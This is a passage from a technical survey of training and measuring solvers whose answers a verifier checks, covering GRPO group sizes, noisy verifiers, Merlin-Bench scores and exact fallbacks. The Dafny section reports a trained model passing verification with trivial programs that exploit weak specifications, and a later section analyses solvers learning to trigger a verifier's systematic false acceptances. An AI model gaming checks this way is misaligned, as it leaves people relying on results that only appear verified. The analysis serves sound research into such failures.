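With μ₊ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the probability is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. It is lower for small groups because they often leave the solver unchanged, and for very large ones because they usually include the rare type. Groups of 8, which many builders can run, are close to the worst size in this example.

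Training can also make a missed solution less likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so reinforcing some solutions takes probability from the others, including correct ones. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a solver choosing among 128,000 possible outputs, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct output rose at every group size. But at intermediate sizes, the correct outputs that became less likely had initially held most of that probability.

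Rad and colleagues predict a similar concentration even with groups so large that no solution is left out. In their analysis, a solution's share of the correct attempts grows only if it exceeds the sum of the squares of all the shares. If two correct solutions have shares of 60% and 40%, the sum is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the first solution's share grows until it accounts for nearly all the correct attempts.

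To slow this down, Plyusov and colleagues multiply the weights in each group by (1 − success rate)^γ. With γ = 1, a group with seven accepted attempts out of eight gets an eighth of its usual weight. For Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on groups of eight, this method raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%.

Verifiability measures success on one attempt per input, with any valid proof accepted, so it may keep rising even as the solver stops producing rare solutions. This loss matters to users who sample many attempts on inputs where the solver's usual method fails.

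### The Dafny run

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, used verdicts from Dafny, a language in which programs include their own specifications. Each problem consisted of an English description, a formal specification and an empty function body for the model to fill in. Tan trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on 618 such problems, with eight attempts at each, and held back 265 for validation.

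An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the program compiled, Dafny verified it, and a separate check found that the model had not altered the specification or switched off verification. A program that passed the other checks but did not verify earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. The partial reward lets the solver learn before it can complete a proof, but the average reward is then not the same as verifiability, because unverified programs can also earn reward.

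| | Training reward | Validation reward | Verified programs in validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.022 | 0–2% |
| Step 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 | 53–58% |
| Step 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 | 49–54% |

The last column follows from the reward rule. If v is the share of programs that are verified and b is the share that compile but are not verified, the average reward is v + 0.1b, and v + b is at most 1. The first row is therefore consistent with a starting model that never completed a proof.

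The run made an estimated 199,662 calls to the verifier. Over the last 70 steps, training reward rose by 0.157 while validation reward fell by 0.042. Tan reads this as overfitting, meaning the model improved on the training problems in ways that did not carry over to new ones.

Tan also inspected the model's programs for five validation problems and found that many of the verified ones were trivial. For Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. Another specification included a helper function that computed the required area of a farm, and the model's program just called that function. Both programs meet their specifications, so the fault lay in the specifications, and training reinforced programs that exploited it.

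Five problems are too few to show how much of the reward came from such programs, but a later filter gives some indication. Tan had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate the problems in a larger benchmark, and kept those whose specifications were faithful, weren't trivial and didn't give away the solution. The filter kept 196 of the 677 problems from the source used in the first run.

On the filtered benchmark, a new run started at a validation reward of 0.003, reached 0.247 at step 120 and fell to 0.097 by step 150. Training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting does not explain the decline. The low start fits how training on groups works, since a solver that hardly ever succeeds gets few groups with any signal. But Tan had also changed the output format and added problems from other sources, so the runs differed in more than the removal of the weak specifications.

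A third run used a model with 30 billion parameters, which had up to four attempts per problem and received Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of filtered validation problems verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan's abstract describes an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% is the final reward of the smaller model in the previous run. The model hardly learned to repair its programs, since 87 of the 90 successful validation episodes in the logs needed only one attempt.

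### Learning from a verifier that errs

Accepting a program that returns 0 for a packing problem is a false acceptance if one judges by the intended task. Rad and colleagues study how many such errors training can tolerate. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the probability that V accepts an attempt that is right, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the probability that it accepts one that is wrong. Their difference is Youden's index,

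J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores the answer has J = 0.

On average, right attempts earn J more reward than wrong ones. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the gap between the average weights of right and wrong attempts is J/σ. In the simplest version of the model of Rad and colleagues, where the solver chooses between one right and one wrong solution, the probability p of choosing the wrong one changes at the rate

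dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If J is above 0, errors therefore die out, and if J is below 0, they take over. At J = 0 there is no trend in either direction.

If a solver is right in 50 of 100 attempts, and the verifier V has TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.2 (so J = 0.7), then V accepts 45 right attempts and 10 wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.55 and its standard deviation σ is about 0.5. Right attempts therefore have an average weight of (0.9 − 0.55)/0.5 = +0.7 and wrong ones have an average weight of (0.2 − 0.55)/0.5 = −0.7, so training makes right answers more common.

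Now let TPR = 0.5 and FPR = 0.6, so that J = −0.1. V accepts 25 right attempts and 30 wrong ones. The mean reward is again 0.55, but right attempts now have an average weight of −0.1 and wrong ones +0.1, so training makes wrong answers more common. In both cases the acceptance rate starts at 55% and then rises, towards 90% as the first solver becomes always right and towards 60% as the second becomes always wrong. A builder who sees only the acceptance rate cannot tell the two cases apart.

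Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming problems with a 3-billion-parameter language model. They marked each attempt by running tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random to set the error rates. Each condition had five runs of 1,410 steps on 10,239 training problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems at the first attempt.

| J | Wrong attempts accepted | Right attempts rejected | Solved after training |
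|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. The size of the collapse at J = −0.1 is harder to explain, because the formula predicts slow decay when J is so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and marked as wrong, and that this lowered J further.

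They also predict that noise with J above 0 slows training without changing the final accuracy. The experiment doesn't settle this, because accuracy still differed widely between conditions when the runs ended.

In the two conditions with J = 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formulas for late training, but those predict the reverse order. The formula for dp/dt predicts the observed order. With 12.8% of attempts correct, σ is about 0.19 when V rejects 70% of correct attempts and 0.44 when it accepts 70% of incorrect ones, so learning should start about 2.3 times as fast with the false rejections. The formula is only a rough guide to the size of the gains, since it gives the condition with J = 0.7 the same starting speed as the false-rejection condition, and the J = 0.7 condition gained far more.

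The coin flips in this experiment affected all wrong attempts equally, so the solver could not learn to cause false acceptances. Real verifiers tend to err on particular kinds of answer. Suppose V accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, all of one kind that V always accepts. J starts at 0.85. But a solver that maximises its acceptance rate will give only this kind of wrong answer, because V accepts it more reliably than right answers. FPR is then 1, and J falls to −0.1 even though V has not changed. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can limit the damage, but in the analysis of Rad and colleagues, a solver trained with negative J still ends up worse than it began.

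Measuring FPR before training therefore doesn't show that a verifier is safe to train against. Soundness bounds FPR by s for every solver that training could produce, so J can be negative only if V accepts right answers at a rate below s. For the GCD verifier, s = 0, so J cannot be negative.

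## Measuring how often the solver proves its answers

After training, the builder has to measure the solver's verifiability. The basic method is to draw inputs from μ, run the solver and V on each, and compute the fraction of runs in which V accepts. This fraction needs an error margin, and it can be high even if the solver always fails on some inputs.

### From a test run to an interval

The builder describes μ precisely enough for someone else to sample from it, for example "two whole numbers from 1 to 10,000, each drawn log-uniformly". They then draw n inputs from μ that were not used to train or tune the solver. The solver gets one attempt at each input, since allowing several would measure a different rate. V makes fresh random choices each time.

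Choosing test inputs is harder when new draws often repeat training inputs. Amit and colleagues tested their GCD solvers on 1,000 pairs held out from training. Log-uniform sampling makes small numbers so common that about three quarters of new draws from μ would already appear in a training set of 10 million pairs. Verifiability is defined as an average over μ, so a test that estimates it should include these repeats. Excluding them measures performance on unseen pairs, which tend to have larger numbers.

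If V accepts k of n inputs, the estimate of verifiability is k/n, with a standard error of

√( (k/n)(1 − k/n) / n ).

For 960 acceptances out of 1,000, the estimate is 0.96 and the standard error is √(0.96 · 0.04 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0062. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 94.8% to 97.2%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for rates near 0 or 1, runs from 94.6% to 97.0%. Halving the width of either interval takes about four times as many inputs.

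The simple formula doesn't work if V accepts all 1,000 proofs, because the interval then has no width. A solver with a failure rate of 0.3% would still have no failures on 1,000 inputs about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The builder can therefore claim with 95% confidence that verifiability is at least 99.7%.

These intervals account only for the random choice of test inputs, not for variation between training runs, and readers still have to trust whoever ran the test. The intervals are also biased upward if the builder used the same test to choose the solver. Amit and colleagues, for example, measured verifiability every 10,000 updates. A builder who keeps the best of several versions measured this way needs a new sample for the final score, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

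The builder should report correctness α alongside verifiability β to show what needs fixing. If s = 0, the test inputs fall into three groups: right answers with accepted proofs (a share of β), right answers with rejected proofs (α − β), and wrong answers (1 − α). For the GCD solver trained on annotated transcripts, these shares were 96.0%, 2.6% and 1.4%. If many right answers have rejected proofs, the solver needs more training on proofs. However, measuring α requires the correct answers, which may not be available for hard problems.

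### Results by class of input

A single verifiability figure, like Bob's benchmark score, doesn't show whether a solver fails at random or always fails on one kind of input. The builder can find out by sorting the inputs into classes and reporting a separate figure for each. For the GCD, each class could contain the inputs with the same Euclidean depth.

Rare classes need samples of their own. A class that makes up 2% of μ contributes only about 20 inputs to a test of 1,000. If V accepts 19 of them, the Wilson interval for that class runs from 76% to 99%, which is too wide to be much use. The builder can instead draw a fixed number of inputs from every class and recover the overall verifiability as a weighted average,

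β = w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ + … ,

where βᵢ is the verifiability on class i and wᵢ is the share of μ in that class.

It is best to choose the classes before looking at the results. With 20 classes, on average one 95% interval will miss its true value, and someone who searches through enough possible classes will find one that looks bad by chance.

### How many accepted answers are wrong

Soundness limits how often V accepts a wrong answer, but a user with an accepted answer wants to know how often such answers are wrong. As in the bound on correctness, a wrong answer and an acceptance occur together with probability at most s(1 − α). Acceptances of any kind have probability β, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong is at most

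s(1 − α)/β.

Suppose a solver attempts a million very hard problems and gets 1% of them right, and V has a soundness error of 1%. The solver gives 10,000 right answers and 990,000 wrong ones. Even if it proves every right answer, V may also accept 1% of the wrong ones, or about 9,900. Almost half of the accepted answers would then be wrong. Similarly, when a disease is rare, even an accurate screening test can give about as many false positives as true positives.

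The table gives the bound for several solvers, each of which proves all its right answers.

| Correctness α | Soundness error s | Largest share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 49.7% |
| 1% | 2⁻²³ | 0.0012% |

In the last row, about one accepted answer in 85,000 is wrong. The share of wrong answers can be much higher if the solver proves few of its right answers. With α = 1%, s = 1% and proofs for a tenth of the right answers, up to 91% of accepted answers may be wrong.

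The builder can also bound this share without knowing any correct answers. Correctness is at least (β − s)/(1 − s), so 1 − α is at most (1 − β)/(1 − s), and the share is at most

s(1 − β) / ((1 − s)β).

For s = 1% and a verifiability of 96%, this is 0.04%. The formula requires a proven value of s, so it doesn't apply when the verifier is a second language model.

Repeating the protocol reduces s quickly. For the solver with α = 1%, 17 rounds of a protocol with soundness error 1/2 are enough to bring the share below one in 1,000. This assumes that the solver still proves all its right answers, but a trained solver can fail in any round.

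### Why a right answer can have a failed proof

Completeness guarantees success only for a perfect prover. For example, a solver might compute both Bézout coefficients correctly but send them in the wrong order. For 212 and 159, it would send (−1, 1), which gives −212 + 159 = −53 instead of 53. V would reject this solver's proofs on almost every pair, even though it does nearly everything the honest prover does.

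A single mistake also invalidates most certificates. In one test case that Shu and colleagues built for language-model agents, the task is to find the largest flow through a network with 24,704 pipes. The certificate must give the flow in every pipe. Changing one of these numbers upsets the balance at a junction, so V rejects. If a solver wrote each number correctly with probability 99.99%, independently of the others, it would get them all right only about 8% of the time.

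Errors multiply over rounds in the same way if the rounds are independent, but they may not be. In the protocol for graph non-isomorphism, a solver can answer every question if it has found a property that distinguishes the two graphs, and otherwise it can only guess. Its result is therefore nearly all or nothing, and extra rounds do little to lower the success rate of a solver that has found such a property.

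### Sumcheck and its unfamiliar questions

In some protocols, V queries values that never occur in the original problem. The main example is the sumcheck protocol, which lets V check a sum over all combinations of zeros and ones without adding up the terms. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's construction for checking circuits runs sumcheck once per layer.

For example, the polynomial f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + x₁ + 3x₁x₂, with all arithmetic modulo 101, has the values 1, 1, 2 and 5 at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The prover therefore claims a sum of 9.

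1. The prover leaves x₁ open, adds up over x₂, and sends g₁(t) = f(t, 0) + f(t, 1) = 2 + 5t. V checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 2 + 7 = 9.
2. V draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 30, and computes g₁(30) = 152, which is 51 modulo 101. The prover must now show that f(30, 0) + f(30, 1) = 51.
3. The prover sends g₂(t) = f(30, t) = 31 + 90t. V checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 31 + 121 = 152, which is again 51.
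4. V draws a second random number, say 77, and computes g₂(77) and f(30, 77) itself. Both are 93, so V accepts.

With v variables, this takes v rounds and one evaluation of f, whereas the sum has 2ᵛ terms.

Now suppose the prover claims a sum of 10. The true g₁ fails V's first check, so the prover has to send something else, such as 2 + 6t. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so V's random number exposes the difference with probability at least 100/101. If it does, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. As *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) states the general bound, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most

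(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δᵥ)/p,

where δⱼ is the largest degree allowed for the polynomial in round j and p is the prime modulus. Here that is 2/101, or about 2%, and a larger prime makes it negligible.

As with graph non-isomorphism, the bound holds only if V's random choices stay hidden from the prover until V sends them. A prover that knew V would draw 30 could claim a sum of 10 and send the polynomial 59 + 94t. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 10 modulo 101, and its value at 30 is 51, the same as the true polynomial's. The prover could then answer the remaining questions honestly, and V would accept the false claim. A tester who reuses V's random numbers across runs lets a prover cheat in the same way.

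The questions about 30 and 77 make the protocol difficult for a trained solver. In the original problem, x₁ and x₂ are always 0 or 1, so a solver may have learned to compute the sum from many examples without ever evaluating f at other values. Transcript Learning would show the solver random questions, but with the modulus near 2⁶¹ that Shu and colleagues use, the solver would almost never see the same number twice. It therefore has to do exact algebra on unfamiliar numbers. It also can't prepare its later polynomials in advance, because each depends on all of V's earlier random numbers.

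### Merlin-Bench

Shu and colleagues' benchmark, Merlin-Bench, measures how often current language models can complete such proofs. It has 100 test cases from 15 families of problems:

- 36 cases in six families ask for a certificate in one message, such as a maximum flow.
- 40 cases in six families use a multi-round protocol, such as sumcheck or graph non-isomorphism.
- 24 cases, eight each, ask for a Lean proof, a verified Dafny program or a DRAT proof.

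All six multi-round protocols have a soundness error below 2⁻²³. Five have perfect completeness, and the sixth rejects an honest prover with probability below 10⁻¹⁰. So when an agent fails, the cause is almost certainly its own error rather than an unlucky draw of V's random numbers.

For each case, a generator produces an instance from a random seed. The agent receives the problem, the message formats and a program for communicating with V. It has one attempt and 600 seconds, including the time V takes to check the proof. The score counts accepted proofs that follow the resource rules and pass a separate audit of the transcript.

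Shu and colleagues tested ten models, each in a harness, the software that lets a model run code and use files. They tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in two harnesses.

| Model and harness | Certificates (36) | Multi-round (40) | Lean, Dafny, DRAT (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
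| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek Harness | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Codex | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Codex | 18 | 7 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3, Codex | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, Codex | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3, Codex | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

The models' scores vary most on the multi-round cases, from 3 to 24. Their ranking also changes with the type of proof. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on the Lean, Dafny and DRAT cases but passed only 13 multi-round cases, compared with Sol's 24. Scores also differ between families within these groups. In results for three of the certificate families, Terra passed five of six flow cases but only one of six cases of MaxSAT, a version of satisfiability in which some clauses can be violated for a penalty.

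Shu and colleagues ran Sol and Terra three times each. Sol passed 62.0 cases on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0, and Terra passed 41.3, with a standard deviation of 2.9. On the multi-round cases, Sol averaged 21.0 and Terra averaged 9.3.

The small spread reflects only repeated runs on the same 100 cases, so it is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable than they take it to be. If we treat the cases as a random sample from a larger pool, 62 passes out of 100 give a 95% interval of 52% to 71% for the pass rate, so Sol's lead over Opus could easily be due to the choice of cases. The uncertainty is probably larger still, because cases from the same family resemble one another.

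### Wrong method or faulty execution

Shu and colleagues also looked at why Sol and Terra failed in the multi-round cases. For each failed run, they judged separately whether Sol or Terra had found an adequate method and whether it had made an execution error, such as writing a malformed message or losing track of the protocol.

| Outcome on the 40 multi-round cases | Sol | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 24 | 9 |
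| Right method, proof not completed | 8 | 7 |
| No adequate method | 8 | 24 |
| Failed runs with an execution error | 7 | 18 |

Half of Sol's failures came after it had found the right method, but Terra's main difficulty was finding one. Terra had the right method in only seven of its 31 failed runs. Shu and colleagues call execution errors a major bottleneck, and 18 of Terra's failed runs contained one. But at least 11 of those 18 also lacked the right method, so fixing the execution error would not have been enough.

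An experiment with different prompts supports this reading. Terra passed 9 of the 40 cases with the standard prompt and 14 with practical advice, such as recording V's messages and leaving time for the final submission. General hints about the mathematics reduced the number of runs without an adequate method from 24 to 18, but Terra still passed only 9 cases. This was because more runs had a roughly right method but failed to complete the proof. When the prompt explained how the instance was built and gave a strategy for solving it, Terra passed 22 cases.

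The time limit matters too. Sol's failed runs lasted 532 seconds on average, close to the 600-second limit, while its successful runs took about 269. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more time, so measured verifiability should always be reported with the time limit.

### The effect of removing tools

Shu and colleagues also tested Sol and Terra on 18 certificate cases with no tools except the connection to V. Sol's passes fell from 12 to 2, and Terra's from 10 to 2. The remaining passes were on small instances of the flow problem and of set cover, where the task is to cover a list of items with sets of low total weight.

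They conclude that tools are essential for practical proof tasks, largely because the certificates are so long. An agent with tools can write a program that outputs thousands of numbers, while a model without them has to produce every number itself. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the models understand the problems. With tools, problems that have well-known fast algorithms were almost too easy. In a separate set of 18 such cases, Sol passed all of them and Terra and Luna passed 17 each.

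Experience with the abstract problems may also help models solve practical ones. Shu and colleagues had Sol and Terra write study guides based on their attempts at the certificate and multi-round cases, then gave the guides to the models for 48 Lean, Dafny and DRAT cases. Terra passed 51.4% with Sol's guide and 36.1% with a guide written without any attempts. Sol's score rose from 64.6% to 72.9% with its own guide, but the standard deviation over three runs was 9.6 points, so that gain could be chance.

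### What the generated instances represent

A Merlin-Bench score is an average over instances that a language-model agent designed to be solvable. General versions of many of these problems are too hard for any known method, so the agent looked for special structure that makes a fast solution possible, then hid it from the models under test. One sumcheck case requires a sum over 2³⁸⁴ combinations, but the generator builds the polynomial so that the sum is a product of 384 short sums. In one non-isomorphism case, a simple program can tell the two graphs apart because only one can have its vertices coloured with two colours so that no neighbours match. The score depends partly on how well a model finds planted structure. Formulas or networks from practice may have different structure, or none that helps.

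The selection of cases also affects the scores. Shu and colleagues kept a case only if GPT-5.6 Sol could complete it within the time limit when given the structure and a reference solution, and at least one weaker model failed without that help. This removed cases that were too hard for Sol even with help, which may favour Sol over models with different strengths. It also removed cases that all the weaker models could solve, which lowers those models' scores. The totals are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model could prove its answers elsewhere. New random seeds don't change this, because they mostly relabel or vary the same constructions.

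The benchmark is also a weak test of correctness on yes-or-no questions, because the claim it asks an agent to prove is always true. For example, an agent never has to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic, only to prove that they are not. Shu and colleagues propose an alternative in which the agent tries to prove both a claim and its opposite, and gets credit only if V accepts exactly one of the proofs. The accepted proof then also gives the answer, with an error probability of at most about 2⁻²² if both protocols have errors of at most 2⁻²³. Nobody would need to know the answer beforehand, so the test could include open problems. None of their reported scores use this version.

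## Using the solver when some proofs are rejected

A solver with a verifiability of 60% gives its user no accepted answer on 40% of inputs. The user can run the solver again, settle for "don't know", or pass the input to a slower method that always finds the answer. These options differ in how much computing time they take and how many inputs they answer.

### Trying again

Let r(x) again be the probability that V accepts the solver's answer and proof on input x. If the user makes k independent tries, at least one of them succeeds with probability

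1 − (1 − r(x))ᵏ.

The average of this probability over μ is the solver's coverage after k tries.

Coverage depends on how the failures are spread over the inputs. If r(x) = 0.6 for every input, ten tries all fail with probability 0.4¹⁰, about 1 in 10,000, so coverage is 99.99%. If the solver instead always succeeds on 60% of inputs and never on the rest, coverage stays at 60% however many tries it makes. Every other solver with a verifiability of 60% has coverage between these extremes, because 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ is a concave function of r and never smaller than r.

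Trying each test input twice shows which extreme is closer. At least one try will succeed on 84% of inputs if failures are spread evenly, and on 60% if the solver is all-or-nothing. The solver must sample its tokens, because if it always outputs the most probable one, the second try will produce the same certificate as the first.

Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) separate the same two causes of failure, which they describe as bad inputs and bad coin tosses, in *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey of algorithms that work on most inputs. Their definition allows a randomised algorithm to output "don't know" often on a fraction δ of the inputs, and to output a wrong answer with probability up to 1/4 on any input. To reduce these errors, the user runs the algorithm many times, gives up if more than a third of the runs end in "don't know", and otherwise takes the majority of the remaining answers. The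 chance that unlucky coin tosses mislead the user then shrinks exponentially with the number of runs, but δ stays the same. With a sound verifier, the user doesn't need a majority, because one accepted proof is enough.

Retrying also takes more tries when it helps less. With a limit of ten tries per input, the solver that fails evenly uses 1.67 on average. The all-or-nothing solver uses 0.6·1 + 0.4·10 = 4.6, and none of its retries succeed.

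If s is above zero, each try also gives a wrong answer another chance of acceptance. On an input that the solver always gets wrong, V accepts one of k answers with probability at most

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

For s = 2⁻¹⁰, the probability that V accepts a wrong answer is at most 0.1% after one try and 9.3% after 100. A user who keeps trying until V accepts has no guarantee, because the bound approaches 1 as the number of tries k grows. The user can avoid this by fixing k in advance and choosing a verifier with a smaller s. If each round of the protocol halves s, seven more rounds offset the effect of 100 tries, though a trained solver may also fail in the added rounds. Certificates with s = 0, such as Bézout coefficients, avoid this risk regardless of the number of tries.

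An answer accepted on the 90th try is also less trustworthy than one accepted on the first. The 89 rejections are evidence that the solver rarely gets this input right, and accepted answers have the highest error rate on such inputs.

### Telling the solver what was wrong

Independent tries don't help on inputs where r(x) is zero. Kong and colleagues propose that V return the reason for each rejection, such as two 5s in row 3 of a Sudoku grid. A program adds this reason to the solver's input for the next try, without changing the solver's parameters. Soundness is unaffected because it holds against every prover, including one that has seen earlier verdicts, as long as V draws new random numbers each time.

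They support the idea with results from route planning. The task is to visit 100 stops, each within its own time window, and the verifier checks that the route does so. One neural method produced invalid routes in 38.22% of cases, and a later method with ten rounds of refinement did so in 0.03%. Because the methods differ, these figures don't isolate the effect of feedback. Ten independent tries with the first method could in principle do even better, since 0.3822¹⁰ is about 0.007%, but only if the failures were spread evenly across problems. The verifier also doesn't check the route's length, so it can accept one much longer than necessary.

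Kong and colleagues also give a weaker example, in which GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, rose from 80% to 91% when the model received feedback from tests it had written itself. They list the 91% as a certified rate, but a program that passes a model's own tests can still be wrong on other inputs. Feedback also helps only if the solver can use it, and Tan's model hardly learned to repair its Dafny programs from error messages.

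### Answering "don't know"

A user who stops after a rejection has, in effect, a different kind of algorithm from the solver alone. Bogdanov and Trevisan define both kinds. For an algorithm A, a ground truth F and inputs x from μ:

- A is a *heuristic algorithm* with error probability δ if Pr[A(x) ≠ F(x)] ≤ δ.
- A is an *errorless heuristic* with failure probability δ if A(x) is either F(x) or "don't know" for every x, and Pr[A(x) = "don't know"] ≤ δ.

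Bob's language model scores 90% on the benchmark, so it is a heuristic algorithm with δ = 0.1 on the benchmark's distribution. An errorless heuristic with the same δ would leave as many questions unanswered as the model gets wrong, but Bob would know which ones. A user can turn an errorless heuristic into an ordinary one by replacing each "don't know" with a guess. For yes-or-no questions, guessing by coin flip halves the failure rate. Nobody knows a general way to do the reverse, because a heuristic algorithm doesn't mark its wrong answers.

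In a search problem, the task is to find an object that the verifier V can check, such as a satisfying assignment for a formula. The user runs the solver, passes its output to V, and replaces everything V rejects with "don't know". If s = 0, the result is an errorless heuristic with failure probability 1 − β, where β is the solver's verifiability. If s is positive, V may still accept a wrong answer, with probability at most s on any given input. The conversion takes one check per input and requires no assumptions about how the solver works.

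The combined algorithm can't yet answer "no" to a yes-or-no question. Suppose the question is whether a formula is satisfiable. If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, V confirms that the answer is yes. If it finds none, the formula may be unsatisfiable or the solver may have missed an assignment, so the combined algorithm must output "don't know" on every unsatisfiable formula. If half the formulas from μ are unsatisfiable, its coverage is at most 50%, even with a perfect solver.

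Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a case where a failed search does prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. They call a search algorithm errorless if, on every satisfiable formula, it outputs either a satisfying assignment or "don't know". On unsatisfiable formulas it may output anything. If such an algorithm outputs an assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula, the formula must be unsatisfiable. This inference requires a mathematical proof that the algorithm never outputs a bad assignment for a satisfiable formula. A typical trained solver has no such proof, so a bad assignment from one doesn't establish whether the formula is satisfiable. Proving that the formula is unsatisfiable requires a separate certificate, such as a DRAT proof.

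### Falling back on an exact method

A builder who has an exact solver can answer every input. Kong and colleagues recommend returning the network's output if V accepts it and otherwise running a sound exact solver. The combination is as reliable as V and the exact solver, however bad the network is. With the Sudoku network AKOrN, V would accept the grids for 89.5% of the harder puzzles and the exact solver would handle the rest, so every puzzle would get a correct solution.

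The guarantee holds only if every output passes through V or comes from the exact solver. A language model that decides when to call a checker doesn't meet this condition. Kong and colleagues cite earlier findings that such models sometimes answer without calling the tool, or call it and then discard its result. They therefore want the surrounding program to run the check, so the model cannot skip it.

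Whether the network saves time is a separate matter. Let t_N be the network's time per input, t_V the time for a check, and t_R the exact solver's average time on the inputs that V rejects. The average time per input is

t_N + t_V + (1 − β)·t_R.

In the Sudoku example, Kong and colleagues say the network takes about 10 milliseconds and the check takes under 1 microsecond. The exact solver Tdoku takes about 2.7 microseconds on a typical puzzle and 42 microseconds on the hardest. Even if every rejected puzzle took 42 microseconds, the exact solver would add only 4.4 microseconds to the average. But with the network included, the total would still be about 10 milliseconds, roughly 240 times as long as Tdoku alone takes on the hardest puzzles. The 89.5% figure also needed 4,096 samples per puzzle, which would take 41 seconds if run one after another at 10 milliseconds each. Kong and colleagues'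 formula for the average time counts only the checks and the exact solver, not the network, though they call the overhead minimal.

Checking each of AKOrN's samples would be better than taking a vote among them, because a program could solve any puzzle for which at least one sample was right. At most 10.5% of the puzzles would then need the exact solver.

Networks are more useful when exact solving is slow. Suppose the network takes 1 second, the exact solver takes 60 seconds on every input, checking takes almost no time, and β = 60%. Switching to the exact solver after one rejection takes 1 + 0.4·60 = 25 seconds on average. Allowing up to ten tries before switching lowers this to 1.67 seconds if every try has a 60% chance of success on every input. If the network instead always succeeds on 60% of inputs and always fails on the rest, allowing ten tries raises the average to 4.6 + 24 = 28.6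 seconds. Another try saves time on average only if its chance of success is greater than the network's time divided by the exact solver's, here 1/60. This chance tends to fall with each rejection, so the user should measure it on test inputs and switch once it drops below that ratio.

The calculation underestimates the average time if the inputs that are hard for the network are also hard for the exact solver. Suppose the exact solver still averages 60 seconds, but takes 130 seconds on the inputs that V rejects and about 13 on the others. The average with one try is then 1 + 0.4·130 = 53 seconds, which is only 12% less than using the exact solver alone, even though the network handles 60% of the inputs.

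### Long waits and missing answers

In the theory of Bogdanov and Trevisan, an exact method that is occasionally very slow is equivalent to an errorless heuristic. An algorithm is efficient on average if, for some polynomial p and some ε > 0, it takes t steps or more on an input of size n with probability at most

p(n)/t^ε.

Long runs are allowed, but longer ones must be rarer. To turn such an algorithm into an errorless heuristic, the user stops it after (p(n)/δ)^(1/ε) steps and outputs "don't know" if it hasn't finished. By the formula, this happens with probability at most δ. To turn an errorless heuristic back into such an algorithm, the user runs it with δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... until it gives an answer.

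The definition avoids the mean running time because a few inputs can dominate the mean. Suppose an algorithm takes 10,000 steps on every 100-bit input except one, on which it takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Under the uniform distribution, the mean is about 10,001 steps. If a different machine squares the number of steps for each input, the usual run takes 100 million steps, but the mean rises to about 2¹⁰⁰ because of one input that is unlikely to come up. A builder who reports the average running time of a solver with a fallback should therefore also report how often the solver's runs exceed various time limits.

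Turning an errorless heuristic into an exact algorithm requires a method that can achieve any failure rate δ > 0, given enough time. A trained solver usually has one failure rate. Retries can lower it when failures come from unlucky sampling, but not below the fraction of inputs with r(x) = 0, on which every attempt fails.

### Checking advice instead of answers

V can also check hints that the model gives to speed up the exact method. *CASP* (Li and Hai, 2026) does this for optimisation problems that have no known efficient exact algorithm. Its model predicts which parts of a problem a solver can ignore and attaches a certificate to each prediction. The program removes only the parts whose certificates V accepts, then solves what is left. If that fails or takes too long, it runs a classical approximation algorithm on the whole problem.

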